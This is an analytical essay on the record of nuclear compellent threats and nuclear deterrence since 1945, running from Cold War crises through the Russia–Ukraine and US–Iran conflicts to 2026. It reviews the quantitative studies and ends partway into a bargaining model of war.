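The Soviet threats to China grew out of a border dispute. On 2 March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao (Damansky in Russian), an island in the Ussuri River, and killed about thirty soldiers. A larger clash followed on 15 March. The Chinese leader, Mao Zedong, apparently meant only to discourage Soviet provocations, and after the second battle he ordered his forces to stop. Soviet leaders did not know this and feared a much larger attack by an army that outnumbered theirs. They threatened nuclear retaliation to deter it.

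Moscow then wanted China to return to talks about the border, but China ignored its proposals. In June, nuclear-capable Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear facilities. This first compellent threat failed, and in late July Mao rejected another offer of high-level talks. He did not believe that the Soviet Union cared enough about the border to fight a nuclear war over it, and Moscow may have weakened the threat by refusing to acknowledge it publicly.

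The second threat reached Beijing through other governments. In August, Soviet diplomats asked foreign communist parties, East European allies and the United States how they would react to a Soviet nuclear strike on China's nuclear facilities. The CIA director, Richard Helms, told reporters about the enquiries on 27 August. The same day, the Chinese leadership put Premier Zhou Enlai in charge of evacuating people and industry from the big cities, and the next day it ordered the border provinces to mobilise. City residents began digging shelters. Mao said the party's leaders should not all stay in Beijing, because one atomic bomb might kill them all.

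Zhou met the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, at Beijing airport on 11 September and told him that China would treat a strike on its nuclear facilities as war and fight to the end. The two agreed on ways to calm the border, but China still insisted that Moscow first accept that the existing borders rested on "unequal treaties". Chinese fears grew again, partly because Kosygin had never ruled out a strike. On 16 September a London newspaper published an article by Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with links to the KGB, which said that Soviet nuclear installations were aimed at Chinese ones. Chinese leaders expected an attack on 1 October, their national day. When none came, they agreed on 7 October to hold talks without preconditions.

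This is the best-documented success of the three. The emergency measures show that China's leaders took the nuclear danger seriously, and they dropped their precondition while they still feared an attack. The main rival explanation is that Beijing had learned through Romania that President Richard Nixon wanted better relations with China, and thought talking to Moscow would help bring that about. Downes and Glaser object that nobody has produced direct evidence of this from Mao or his inner circle, and that Chinese notes of the key meeting with the Romanians do not mention Nixon's message.

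The Soviet Union may not have intended to carry out its threat. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, points out that Louis ended his article by saying that Moscow showed "no noticeable preparations for war". He also quotes Michael Gerson, whose detailed study of the conflict found no available evidence that Soviet leaders ever seriously contemplated a nuclear strike. But China had good reason to believe that they might strike. The Soviet Union thought it could destroy China's small arsenal in a first strike, so the attack it was discussing would have removed a rival's weapons as well as punishing its refusal to talk.

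But the Soviet Union won very little, and it made most of the concessions in the talks that followed. Sechser and Fuhrmann therefore call this at best a "feeble" success. Downes and Glaser reply that the threat should be judged by whether it achieved what was demanded, which was only that China negotiate. Both points are fair, because the threat worked but China gave up little by complying.

### The threats that failed

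**Suez, 1956.** Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt in late October 1956, after it nationalised the Suez Canal. On 5 November, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, sent letters demanding that they stop. In his letter to London, he asked what position Britain would be in if stronger states attacked it with modern weapons such as rockets. He made the same demand of Israel without a nuclear threat. The attackers stopped, but under American economic pressure, and Bulganin's letter does not appear to have worried the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, or his colleagues very much. The Soviet Union had little at stake and could not yet carry out a nuclear strike on the countries it was threatening. Historians with access to Soviet records have confirmed that it was bluffing.

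**Berlin, 1958 and 1961.** Khrushchev twice demanded that American, British and French troops leave West Berlin. Around the first demand, the Soviet Union carried out more than twenty nuclear tests and stationed nuclear missiles in East Germany. Around the second, it carried out about fifty tests. But Khrushchev explicitly threatened only to retaliate if the West used nuclear weapons first. He set deadlines, extended them and finally dropped them, and he never signed the separate treaty with East Germany that would have forced the West to fight for access to the city. American officials concluded that he would not carry out his threats, and the troops stayed. A count of crisis outcomes can score 1961 as a Soviet win because East Germany built the Berlin Wall that year and the West left it standing, even though the nuclear signals were not meant to obtain the wall.

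**Vietnam, 1969.** Nixon wrote privately to the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh, that without a breakthrough by 1 November he would have to take "measures of great consequence and force". Ho rebuffed him. American nuclear forces were on alert from 13 to 30 October, and bombers carrying nuclear weapons circled over the polar ice cap. Nixon hoped to frighten the Soviet Union into putting pressure on its ally. *Was Iran About to Get Nuked?* recounts that he had described the idea to his aide H. R. Haldeman as the "Madman Theory", meaning that the enemy should believe he might do anything to end the war.

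Nixon wanted Moscow, but not the American public, to notice the alert, so the military avoided conspicuous steps such as sending bombers to civilian airports. This made the alert so limited that it looked like a bluff. No one clearly told the Soviet leaders what it was for, either. Their crisis with China was still going on, and they could have taken the alert for an American move in that dispute. The deadline passed and nothing happened. Because the Soviet leaders did not understand the threat, its failure is weak evidence of how a clear one would have fared.

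**Egypt, 1973.** During the Yom Kippur War, President Anwar Sadat asked for a joint American and Soviet force to enforce a ceasefire. Israel had encircled one of his armies, and he feared it might advance on Cairo. Nixon refused in a note that asked Sadat to consider the consequences for Egypt if "the two great nuclear countries" confronted each other on its soil. Sadat dropped the request, but many more steps would have had to follow the note before anyone used nuclear weapons. An American nuclear alert at about the same time was meant for the Soviet Union, and Sadat dismissed it as blackmail, according to a second-hand Soviet account. He also had other ways to save his army, so he may have given up little by dropping the request.

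**India and Pakistan, 2001–02.** After militants attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India demanded that Pakistan stop supporting cross-border terrorism and hand over twenty wanted men. It sent 800,000 troops to the border, moved nuclear-capable missiles into Punjab and tested another. Pakistan also had nuclear weapons, and its plans allowed it to use them first. When it tested missiles of its own in May 2002, the Indian foreign ministry said it was "not particularly impressed by these missile antics". India's leaders spoke of nuclear weapons only as a response to a Pakistani nuclear attack, and the army stayed at the border for months. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, made some superficial promises and soon went back on them.

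### Russia and Ukraine since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine has produced far more nuclear rhetoric than any of the earlier cases. The American broadcaster Voice of America counted 135 Russian "nuclear threats" between February 2022 and December 2024. Perkovich concluded that most were frightening allusions to Russia's nuclear strength, or gestures that did not change the readiness of its forces. The effect of the threats is better judged by looking separately at what Russia wanted from Ukraine and what it wanted from Ukraine's supporters.

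Russia wanted Ukraine to stop resisting and, later, to accept the loss of the regions that Russia had annexed. The most serious nuclear episode came in September and October 2022, when Ukrainian forces were advancing. Russia announced that it was annexing four partly occupied regions and pledged to protect them "with all available forces and means". This amounted to a demand that Ukraine halt its offensive. Perkovich writes that public and secret evidence indicated that Russian military leaders were preparing the ground for the possible use of smaller nuclear weapons against the Ukrainian advance. Podvig (2026), in *The limits of nuclear threats*, is more cautious and says that nobody knows for certain whether Russia was considering it.

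Ukraine kept advancing. In November 2022 it retook the city of Kherson, in one of the regions Russia had just declared its own, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. Andreas Umland and Mariana Budjeryn argue in the Polish magazine Nowa Europa Wschodnia that Kyiv has continued to cross Russia's red lines since then. As they point out in the Ukrainian version of their article, Ukraine has said since 2025 that it would accept the current front line as the basis for a ceasefire. This offer has not satisfied Moscow. It would be a painful concession, but Ukraine made it after three years of conventional war, and nothing ties it to a particular nuclear threat.

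Podvig says the threats were weak partly because of Russia's own published doctrine. In 2022 it reserved nuclear weapons for responding to a nuclear attack or to conventional aggression that put "the very existence of the state" in jeopardy. Losing the war in Ukraine did not plausibly meet that condition, since Russia could survive by withdrawing its troops. Annexing the occupied regions looked like an attempt to turn their loss into a threat to the state, but most of the world, including Russia's allies, did not recognise the annexation. In November 2024 Russia loosened the wording to cover a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity. Podvig doubts that this made a nuclear defence of the occupied regions any easier to justify.

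He also emphasizes the reaction abroad. The UN General Assembly deplored Russia's decision to raise the readiness of its nuclear forces. The leaders of China and India spoke publicly against any use of nuclear weapons, and in November 2022 the G20 countries declared that even threatening to use them was "inadmissible". Russia responded by denying that it planned to use them and affirming that it was bound by its doctrine. The threats therefore harmed Russia diplomatically, but nobody outside the Kremlin knows how close it came to ordering a nuclear attack, so we cannot tell whether the protests prevented one.

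Russia's warnings to the West worked better. They were mostly deterrent, meant to keep governments from intervening or sending certain weapons. Real Clear Defense (2026) argues that fear of escalation limited Western support for Ukraine from the first weeks of the war, although American officials saw no change in Russia's nuclear posture. German Chancellor Olaf Scholz refused Ukraine's requests for long-range missiles, and President Joe Biden long refused to let Ukraine use American ones against targets inside Russia. Responsible Statecraft's *Turns out having nukes provided the US very little leverage* concludes that the threats gained Russia some time but did not stop NATO countries from supplying advanced weapons. Blank (2025), in *Vladimir Putin's endless nuclear threats are a sign of Russian weakness*, likewise calls them only partially successful.

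It is hard to say how much of this hesitation the threats themselves caused, because Western leaders would have worried about fighting a country with thousands of nuclear weapons even if Putin had never mentioned them. The delays are good evidence that Russia's arsenal made the West cautious, but weaker evidence that each new warning added to that caution. The threats' effect may also have faded. Desyatnikov (2026), in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, argues that the signalling constrained aid under Biden but had backfired by late October 2025, when it failed to intimidate President Donald Trump.

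The warnings continued through the autumn of 2026. Around the start of October, Russia said it would answer any attempt to isolate Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, with "all its arsenal, including nuclear weapons". *With hybrid attacks and nuclear bluster, Putin aims to end Europe's support* (Belton, 2026) reports that NATO called the threat irresponsible, and that within days the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, travelled to Kyiv and announced another $1.5 billion in aid.

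In November the aim was closer to compellence. Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote that Russian doctrine gave Moscow the right, and sometimes the duty, to use every means it had, including nuclear weapons. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2026), an American research group, such statements were meant to get Western governments to make Ukraine stop its drone and missile strikes on Russia. Medvedev added that Moscow had so far seen no direct need to use nuclear weapons. Putin had apparently gone further in private. *Russian Diplomat Warns Nuclear War 'Inching Closer' With NATO* (Lemon, 2026) reports that Trump's envoy Jared Kushner said Putin had assured American negotiators that he did not intend to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. Such an assurance, given without any Ukrainian concession, removes much of Ukraine's reason to make one.

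### American demands on Iran in 2025 and 2026

The United States has fought Iran twice in the past two years without openly threatening to use nuclear weapons. In June 2025 it joined an Israeli campaign by bombing Iran's nuclear facilities. Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar, and a ceasefire took effect on 24 June. The bombing was mainly brute force, meant to wreck the facilities whether or not Iran agreed to anything.

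The second war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. On 6 March, Trump wrote that there would be no deal with Iran except "UNCONDITIONAL SURRENDER!" Iran did not surrender. It attacked Israel, American bases and Gulf states, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for the world's oil. Trump then narrowed his demands to a deal that included reopening the strait, and threatened to destroy Iran's power plants and bridges if he did not get one.

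On 7 April, as his deadline approached, Trump wrote, "A whole civilization will die tonight". Analysts disagree about whether this was a nuclear threat. *Was Iran About to Get Nuked?* treats it as one, arguing that destroying a civilisation would take multiple nuclear explosions. Responsible Statecraft says that Washington made no explicit nuclear threat during the war, apart from Trump's angry outbursts online, and that there is no public evidence that Iran's leaders thought a nuclear attack was plausible.

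The post is best regarded as a borderline case. Like the Potsdam Declaration, it threatened destruction without naming the means, and Downes and Glaser date the American nuclear threat to Japan from the bombing of Hiroshima, not from that declaration. Iran, unlike Japan, knew that the United States had nuclear weapons. But Trump had already threatened to bomb power plants and bridges, so the post could easily be read as a conventional threat, and *Was Iran About to Get Nuked?* mentions no step that would have committed him to a nuclear attack.

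That evening the two sides agreed to a two-week ceasefire, under which Iran was to reopen the strait. There are several reasons to doubt that the threat worked. Pakistan had been mediating for weeks, and Washington had reportedly pressed it to arrange a truce. Trump accepted Iran's ten-point proposal, which included lifting all sanctions, as a "workable basis on which to negotiate", which is far from unconditional surrender. Two days later there was no sign that Iran was letting ships through. If fear did influence Iran, it may have been fear of the expected bombing of its power plants.

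The fighting has not fully ended. Talks in April failed, and the United States blockaded Iran by sea. On 17 June the two presidents signed a memorandum that lifted both blockades and gave negotiators sixty days to agree on final terms, but the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July. As of early December 2026, the crisis in the strait continues, the United States is leading a campaign to isolate Iran economically, and Khamenei's son is supreme leader. The United States has badly damaged Iran but has not obtained the surrender Trump demanded.

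### What the successes had in common

In each of the three plausible successes, the target's leaders expected something terrible to happen soon. Japan's cabinet expected more atomic bombs, Khrushchev expected an invasion that would turn nuclear, and Mao's government was evacuating its cities. In the failures, the targets had no such expectation. Eden was not very worried, American officials did not believe Khrushchev over Berlin, Soviet leaders could not tell what Nixon's alert meant, and India's army waited at the border until its threat lost force.

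The two Soviet threats to China offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison. The countries, the demand and the arsenals were the same in June and in August, but in August Moscow was also discussing a nuclear strike with other governments, and Beijing found out. The comparison is imperfect because the pressure had been building for months by then. Still, it suggests that Mao, who had known about the Soviet arsenal all along, gave in because he revised his view of Soviet intentions.

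The threatener also had a large nuclear advantage in all three successes, but none in several of the failures. The Soviet Union was behind the United States during the Berlin crises and could not reach its targets in 1956, and India faced another nuclear power. But an advantage was not enough. The Soviet Union had the same advantage over China when its first threat failed, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons.

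Strong interests also helped, but they were not enough on their own. The United States was fighting a world war in 1945 and faced missiles close to its coast in 1962, and Soviet leaders in 1969 feared that China might overrun their troops. At Suez, the Soviet Union had little to lose by backing down. Russia has enormous interests at stake in Ukraine, yet its threats have not made Kyiv submit.

How much the target had to give up also mattered. China only had to attend talks, and the Soviet Union had to remove recently installed missiles in exchange for two American concessions. Japan is the exception, since it had to accept defeat and occupation, but it was already losing the war and had some reason to think the emperor would remain. Russia has asked much more of Ukraine, which is still able to fight, and Trump's demand in March 2026 offered Iran's leaders nothing in return for surrender.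 A small demand did not guarantee success, since the first threat to China failed.

With so few cases, some of these shared features may be accidental, but the size of the gains is less open to dispute. The largest gain that a nuclear compellent threat has plausibly helped to win since 1945 is the removal of missiles from Cuba, and the United States had to make concessions in return.

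## How well nuclear weapons protect their owners

No country has ever conquered a nuclear-armed state, whereas nuclear threats have won only small gains. But the absence of conquest is weaker evidence that nuclear weapons protect their owners than it seems. Conquest has been rare since 1945 for all kinds of states, and most of the nine countries that now have nuclear weapons would be hard to conquer without them. Added together, these countries have had nuclear weapons for roughly 500 years. If similar countries without nuclear weapons each faced a one in a thousand risk of conquest per year, there would still be a 60 percent chance of no conquests in 500 such years, so the claim that nuclear weapons protect their owners needs other support.

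### Counting attacks that did not happen

A state that does not attack may never have meant to, so anyone counting deterrent successes has to show that a government planned an attack and gave it up out of fear. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, separates deterrence into two stages: general deterrence, which keeps a state from making any challenge, and immediate deterrence, which begins once a state has made a challenge and the defender answers with a threat. Researchers can normally count only cases of immediate deterrence, because general deterrence leaves no crisis to record. Sechser points out that some of the most important deterrent threats work without anyone stating them.

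The best-known count, Huth and Russett's *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984), covers 54 crises from 1900 to 1980 in which one state threatened another and a third tried to protect the target. In their revised data of 1988, the protector's threat succeeded in 34 of 58 cases. Lebow and Stein reviewed the same material and accepted only ten cases, with at most two successes. They discarded most of the others because they saw too little evidence that the challenger seriously meant to attack or that the protector seriously meant to fight. Huth and Russett, who had relied on statements and troop movements, replied that Lebow and Stein had no consistent rule for judging leaders' intentions.

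| Threats counted | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrent threats on behalf of another state (Huth and Russett) | 34 of 58 | 59% |
| The same material as Lebow and Stein read it | At most 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Compellent threats, 1918–2001 (Sechser) | 87 of 210 | 41% |
| Compellent threats by nuclear states against non-nuclear ones (Sechser) | 6 of 33 | 18% |

Sechser's rates are higher here than in his later work with Fuhrmann, partly because he includes targets that complied after the challenger had used some force.

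The success rates of 59 percent for deterrence and 41 percent for compellence measure different things, so the gap does not show that deterrence works 18 percentage points more often. A deterrent threat counts as a success if the challenger does not attack, even if the challenger was only bluffing. A compellent threat counts as a success only if the target complies in full, so a threat that wins half of the province demanded counts as a failure. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* treats compromise as a separate outcome between success and failure, which would change the deterrence rate again.

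Huth and Russett's cases also provide little evidence on whether nuclear weapons protect their owners. The defenders were protecting someone else, and before 1945 none of them had nuclear weapons. Deterrence succeeded more often when the local military balance favoured the defender and when the defender had close economic and political ties to the threatened state. Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, later modelled each side as anticipating the other's choices and found that nuclear weapons did influence the decisions of attackers and defenders.

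The largest problem is that datasets of crises leave out the cases in which no crisis occurred. Suppose 100 governments each want a neighbour's province, and each neighbour has a strong protector. Eighty do nothing. Twenty issue a threat, and ten of those back down when the protector mobilises. A dataset of crises would show a success rate of 50 percent, although 90 provinces stayed safe. But perhaps 60 of the 80 quiet governments would have done nothing even without a protector, in which case the protectors saved at most 30 provinces. The dataset contains only the 20 crises, so it cannot show how many of the quiet governments were deterred.

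Fearon shows that strong general deterrence can make immediate deterrence look weak. In 1903 Germany was using gunboats to make Venezuela pay its debts, and expected no resistance from the United States. When the Americans massed warships in the Caribbean, Germany accepted arbitration, although it was far from clear that President Theodore Roosevelt would have fought. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, apparently thought Russia was about as likely as not to fight for Serbia, but he backed Austria anyway. Russia's mobilisation was a much more credible threat than Roosevelt's warships, but it could not deter a government that had already accepted the risk. The same selection effect could make nuclear weapons look useless in a list of attacks on their owners, because the list would include only the most determined attackers.

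### Do nuclear-armed states fight less?

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing how often states with and without nuclear weapons get into conflicts, whether or not anyone made a threat. One earlier estimate was that war is about 2.7 million times less likely between two nuclear-armed states than between two states without nuclear weapons. That figure is implausible. If two rivals without them had a one in a thousand chance of going to war in a given year, two nuclear-armed rivals would fight about once every 2.7 billion years. But India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons.

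*Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) used methods better suited to the data and found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs. This does not rule out an effect. Nine nuclear-armed states make only 36 pairs, many with no serious quarrel, and wars are so rare that even a large reduction could go unnoticed in such a small group.

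Bell and Miller also found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly more or less prone to low-level conflict. Some theorists expect more small clashes between such states, because each trusts that neither will let a clash grow into a nuclear war. Bell and Miller did find more low-level conflict, though not more war, when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. They attribute this to states acquiring wider interests after they get the bomb, rather than to the bomb letting them attack stronger conventional armies safely.

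Nuclear weapons seem to make opponents more careful once a crisis has begun. *Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and allowed for two possible selection effects. Opponents of nuclear-armed states held back from violent aggression, but the weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. States that were still developing nuclear weapons had more crises than others, possibly because governments tend to want the bomb when they already have dangerous enemies.

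*Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (Suh 2023), a reanalysis of Bell and Miller's findings, provides the most favourable evidence for deterrence. Suh objected that Bell and Miller had pooled every possible pair of states in one model. Most pairs, such as Bolivia and Mongolia, have nothing to fight about, so they are a poor comparison for the United States and Iran. Pooling also risks attributing behaviour to nuclear weapons when it has other causes, since the United States would probably intervene abroad more often than Bolivia even if it had no bomb. With methods that handle such differences better, the evidence that nuclear weapons make states more aggressive was no longer robust. Suh did find a robust deterrent effect, with nuclear-armed states less likely to become targets in military disputes.

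In *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons*, a plain summary of the same research, Suh (2022) adds that this holds whether or not the opponent also has nuclear weapons. The disputes include threats and displays of force as well as fighting, so a lower rate of disputes does not necessarily mean a lower risk of invasion.

The studies disagree about how often nuclear-armed states get into conflicts. Beardsley and Asal found that they face about as many crises as other states, Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict with non-nuclear states, and Suh found fewer disputes. The results may differ partly because the studies count different events. Hidden differences between the states could also bias the results. If states with dangerous enemies seek the bomb, it will look less protective than it is, and if its owners also have strong armies, it will look more protective. Still,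 the statistics moderately favour deterrence over compellence. Two of the three studies found that opponents hold back in some way, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann found no nuclear advantage in compellence under any of their measures.

### Attacks on nuclear-armed states

States without nuclear weapons have often fought states that had them. *Tempting Fate* (Avey 2019) cites a widely used list that includes sixteen such wars between 1945 and 2010, and nineteen in which neither side had nuclear weapons. These totals do not show how well the weapons protect their owners. Far fewer pairs of states have one nuclear-armed member than have none, so the sixteen wars represent a much higher rate per pair. But the United States and the Soviet Union had interests and troops all over the world, and several of the wars, such as the Gulf War of 1991, were fought far from the nuclear state's own territory.

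Direct attacks on nuclear-armed states were much rarer until recently. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* counts only four: the Chinese attack on Soviet troops in 1969, the Arab attack on Israel in 1973, Argentina's seizure of the Falklands in 1982 and Pakistan's operation at Kargil. This leaves out China's attack on American troops in Korea in 1950. The four listed attacks all concerned disputed or outlying land, whereas the attacks since 2024 have reached much further into the homelands of nuclear powers.

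| Date | Attacker and nuclear-armed target | What came under attack | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1973 | Egypt and Syria against Israel | Land that Israel had occupied since 1967 | Conventional counterattack |
| April 1982 | Argentina against Britain | The Falkland Islands | Naval expedition that retook the islands |
| 2024–26 | Iran against Israel | Cities, military sites and a nuclear reactor | Air strikes and missile defence |
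| May 2025 | India and Pakistan against each other | Targets on both sides of the border | Ceasefire after four days |
| June 2025 | Ukraine against Russia | Bases for nuclear-capable bombers | Drones and missiles fired at Kyiv |

Egypt's 1973 attack on Israel shows how a weaker state can attack a nuclear-armed one while still taking the danger seriously. Egypt's leaders found the loss of the Sinai Peninsula intolerable. They must have known that Israel valued it too, since Israel had fought to take it in 1967 and to keep it in 1969–70. But Egypt was trying to recover its own land, not to destroy Israel. According to Knowt's *1010 notes*, a student summary of Avey's 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay *When Nuclear Weapons Fail to Deter*, Egyptian leaders also communicated how limited their offensive was, so that Israel would not overestimate the threat and resort to nuclear weapons.

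Argentina's aim was narrower still. It wanted the Falkland Islands, some 8,000 miles from Britain, and losing them would not have endangered the British state. Britain could have destroyed Buenos Aires with nuclear weapons, and Argentina had none with which to retaliate, but Britain sent ships and troops instead.

Avey's explanation is that weaker states work out where the nuclear power's red lines are and try not to cross them. Using nuclear weapons has serious drawbacks even against an enemy that cannot retaliate with its own. It may ruin the land in dispute, harm friends and neutrals, bring in other countries and persuade more states to build a bomb. The military benefit may also be small. Avey cites a 1990 Pentagon study that concluded that destroying a single division of Iraq's Republican Guard would take 17 tactical nuclear weapons. An attacker can add to these drawbacks by finding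 a powerful ally, as China did in 1950 when it sought Soviet air support before sending troops into Korea. It can also keep the threat to its opponent too small to justify using nuclear weapons.

A sceptic could answer that weak states have limited aims because they cannot achieve anything more. Egypt might have stopped in the Sinai even if Israel had never built a bomb. Avey replies that leaders of non-nuclear states often took the other side's arsenal into account in their planning. He also argues that militarily strong non-nuclear states have to be the most careful, because they are the ones that could give a nuclear power a reason to use its weapons. The Soviet Union in 1948 fits this argument. It had a powerful army in Europe and no bomb, and it blockaded West Berlin without attacking the Western garrisons. But Soviet leaders had other reasons to avoid a war with the United States three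 years after the last one, so the case supports Avey's argument but doesn't prove it.

Ukraine has tested these limits more than any other country. In August 2024 its army seized part of Kursk, a region internationally recognised as Russian. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, Ukrainian agents launched drones from trucks parked near air bases deep inside Russia. According to Ukrainian figures in *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), they destroyed at least ten bombers and damaged 41 aircraft in all. The American estimate was 20 aircraft hit, ten of them destroyed. Russia had insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response, but it responded by firing 400 drones and 40 missiles at Kyiv.

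This is a difficult case for Avey, who predicts that a nuclear-armed state's critical military assets will not face major danger in such a war. The damage has also accumulated. The Lithuanian news site 15min reports in *Rusija neteko pusės strateginių bombonešių Tu-95MS* (2026) that Russian crews flew only 24 Tu-95MS bombers in October 2026, out of a prewar fleet of 55. Cole reports in *Map Shows Long Range Ukraine Strike That Damaged Five Jets Deep In* that Ukraine said in November it had hit five more aircraft at a base about 420 miles from the border. However, Russia can still use its land-based missiles and submarines to retaliate after any attack, and these strikes do not put its government or army in danger of collapse.

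Ukraine's experience does not show that attacking a nuclear power is safe. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, notes that in 2022 American agencies put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50 percent if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. The estimate was never tested, because Ukrainian troops did not get that far. Still, it suggests that Ukraine's successful strikes are weak evidence of what would follow a larger attack.

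Iran's attacks on Israel are harder to describe as limited. Iran fired missiles at Israel in April and October 2024, and again during the wars of 2025 and 2026. In March 2026 it targeted the reactor at Dimona, which produces plutonium. The *Foreign Affairs* essay regards this as a sign that Israel's nuclear deterrent has become "a magnet for attack". But by then Israel and the United States had already killed Iran's supreme leader and were bombing the country, so Iran had little to gain from restraint. Its missiles could kill people in Israeli cities but could not overrun the country, and Israel's air defences stopped many of them. Israel did not hint at a nuclear response to the attack on Dimona. Iran's limited capabilities therefore restricted these attacks at least as much as its own choices did.

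India and Pakistan fought from 7 to 10 May 2025, although each could retaliate against the other with nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Powers, Conventional Wars* (Malkasian and Constantino, 2025) describes their most intense combat since 1999, with artillery fire, bombs, cruise missiles and drones. Bunn calls it the first large-scale air combat and exchange of missile and drone strikes between nuclear-armed states.

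The fighting stopped after four days, and analysts disagree about how much nuclear weapons have restrained India and Pakistan. The Nautilus Institute's *Escalation dynamics under the nuclear shadow* says that deterrence has undoubtedly helped to prevent a full-scale war since 1998. The *Foreign Affairs* essay describes a less direct effect, in which fear of a nuclear war makes outside powers step in, as the United States did in 2025. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Conditional restraint* argues that nuclear deterrence does not explain even India's decision not to cross into Pakistani-held territory at Kargil.

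### What the weapons protect

The *Foreign Affairs* essay's conclusion from the recent wars that "nuclear deterrence is not working" is too broad, and the essay itself describes an important exception. Since 2022 NATO countries have sent Ukraine large quantities of weapons, and Russia has attacked the shipments once they enter Ukraine but has left NATO territory alone. This restraint is better evidence of deterrence than the absence of conquest, because Russia has an obvious military reason to strike the supply routes and plenty of missiles that could reach them. NATO has also kept its own forces out of the war. Part of Russia's caution must come from NATO's conventional strength rather than its nuclear weapons.

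Nuclear weapons appear to protect the survival of the state, meaning its government, its main population centres as a whole, and its ability to keep defending itself. No military attack has seriously threatened these in a nuclear-armed state. This protection may not require a large arsenal, since Fanlo and Sukin found that a far larger arsenal brought no advantage in crises against a state with a small one. Nuclear weapons protect a state only from other states. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 despite having tens of thousands of them.

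Outlying territory and occupied land are much less secure than the homeland, as Britain and Israel found, and so are troops abroad, as the United States found in Korea. Nuclear weapons do not make the homeland immune to limited strikes either, even on cities or parts of the nuclear forces. Ukraine occupied undisputed Russian soil in Kursk without provoking a nuclear attack, so it is hard to define what nuclear weapons protect by territory alone. How much the attacker could go on to take or destroy seems to matter more. An army advancing on the capital would threaten the state itself, unlike a weaker army's raid into a border region, and no state has yet tried such an advance against a nuclear power.

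## Why a threat to destroy is hard to believe when the aim is gain

A government that receives a nuclear threat must judge whether the other side would carry it out. Sechser and Fuhrmann observe that carrying out a threat can hurt the side that makes it as well as the target. In *Standoffs* they argue that this makes nuclear threats believable when a state is defending its existence, but hard to believe when it wants something more. They give three reasons: nuclear weapons cannot seize what the threatening state demands, using them would do the user great harm, and a state that demands something seldom has its own survival at stake.

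### What nuclear weapons can do, and at what price

Most demands concern things that someone would have to take and hold, such as a city, land or a group of hostages. A nuclear strike could clear the defenders out of a province, but it might also ruin the province. In 2001 the United States demanded that Afghanistan hand over Osama bin Laden. Nuclear weapons could not have helped to find him, which took about ten years of military and intelligence work. In other disputes nuclear weapons could have worked, but so could conventional forces. Britain, for example, might have used nuclear weapons to destroy Egyptian units near the Suez Canal in 1956, but it already had enough conventional forces there. Sechser and Fuhrmann concluded in 2013 that compellent threats work better if the challenger can credibly threaten to seize the disputed thing and would suffer little from carrying out the threat,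 two conditions that nuclear weapons do not meet.

According to *Standoffs*, a state that used nuclear weapons for gain could also face economic sanctions, isolation and new alliances against it. No state has used nuclear weapons since 1945, so nobody can measure how severe the backlash would be, and Sechser and Fuhrmann reason from the response to smaller offences. Britain and France provoked an international uproar at Suez with conventional force, so they could have expected far worse if they had used nuclear weapons.

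Leaders are reluctant to use nuclear weapons partly because of what scholars call the nuclear taboo. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that leaders, especially American ones, came to see nuclear use as wrong in itself, not only imprudent. T. V. Paul, another political scientist, instead described a tradition of non-use, which states keep up partly to protect their reputations. On either view, leaders tend to rule out nuclear weapons before they weigh the advantages and disadvantages of using them. Sechser and Fuhrmann know of no senior American official who suggested using them against Serbia in 1999, although the United States was steadily increasing the pressure.

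The taboo against using nuclear weapons may be weaker among the public than among officials. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist laboratory. Many more chose the nuclear strike when told it was much more likely to destroy the target. Even a government that believed its voters would forgive nuclear use would have to consider foreign reactions like those Russia faced after 2022.

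The reaction to a state's use of nuclear weapons would probably depend on its reason for using them. In its 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally break international law. But it could not decide whether this was true in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake. This possible exception would not cover a state that destroyed a city to take a province.

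Survival is rarely at stake for the side that makes demands. *Standoffs* lists 41 failed compellent threats by nuclear-armed states between 1945 and 2001. Neither the challenger nor even its government was in danger of destruction in any of them. The challengers cared enough about several of these disputes to go to war, but not enough to accept the consequences of using nuclear weapons.

### A model of when each side would fight

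In the standard bargaining model of war, these costs can help a state keep what it has without helping it gain more. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) treats war as a costly gamble over something two states could have divided peacefully. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) uses a similar model that starts from an existing division.

Suppose that states A and B share a territory of size 1, of which A holds a share *q*. If they fight, the winner takes everything. A wins with probability *p*, and the war costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*, measured on the same scale as the territory. A can therefore expect *p* − *a* from a war. It prefers fighting to keeping what it has only if

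*p* − *a* > *q*.

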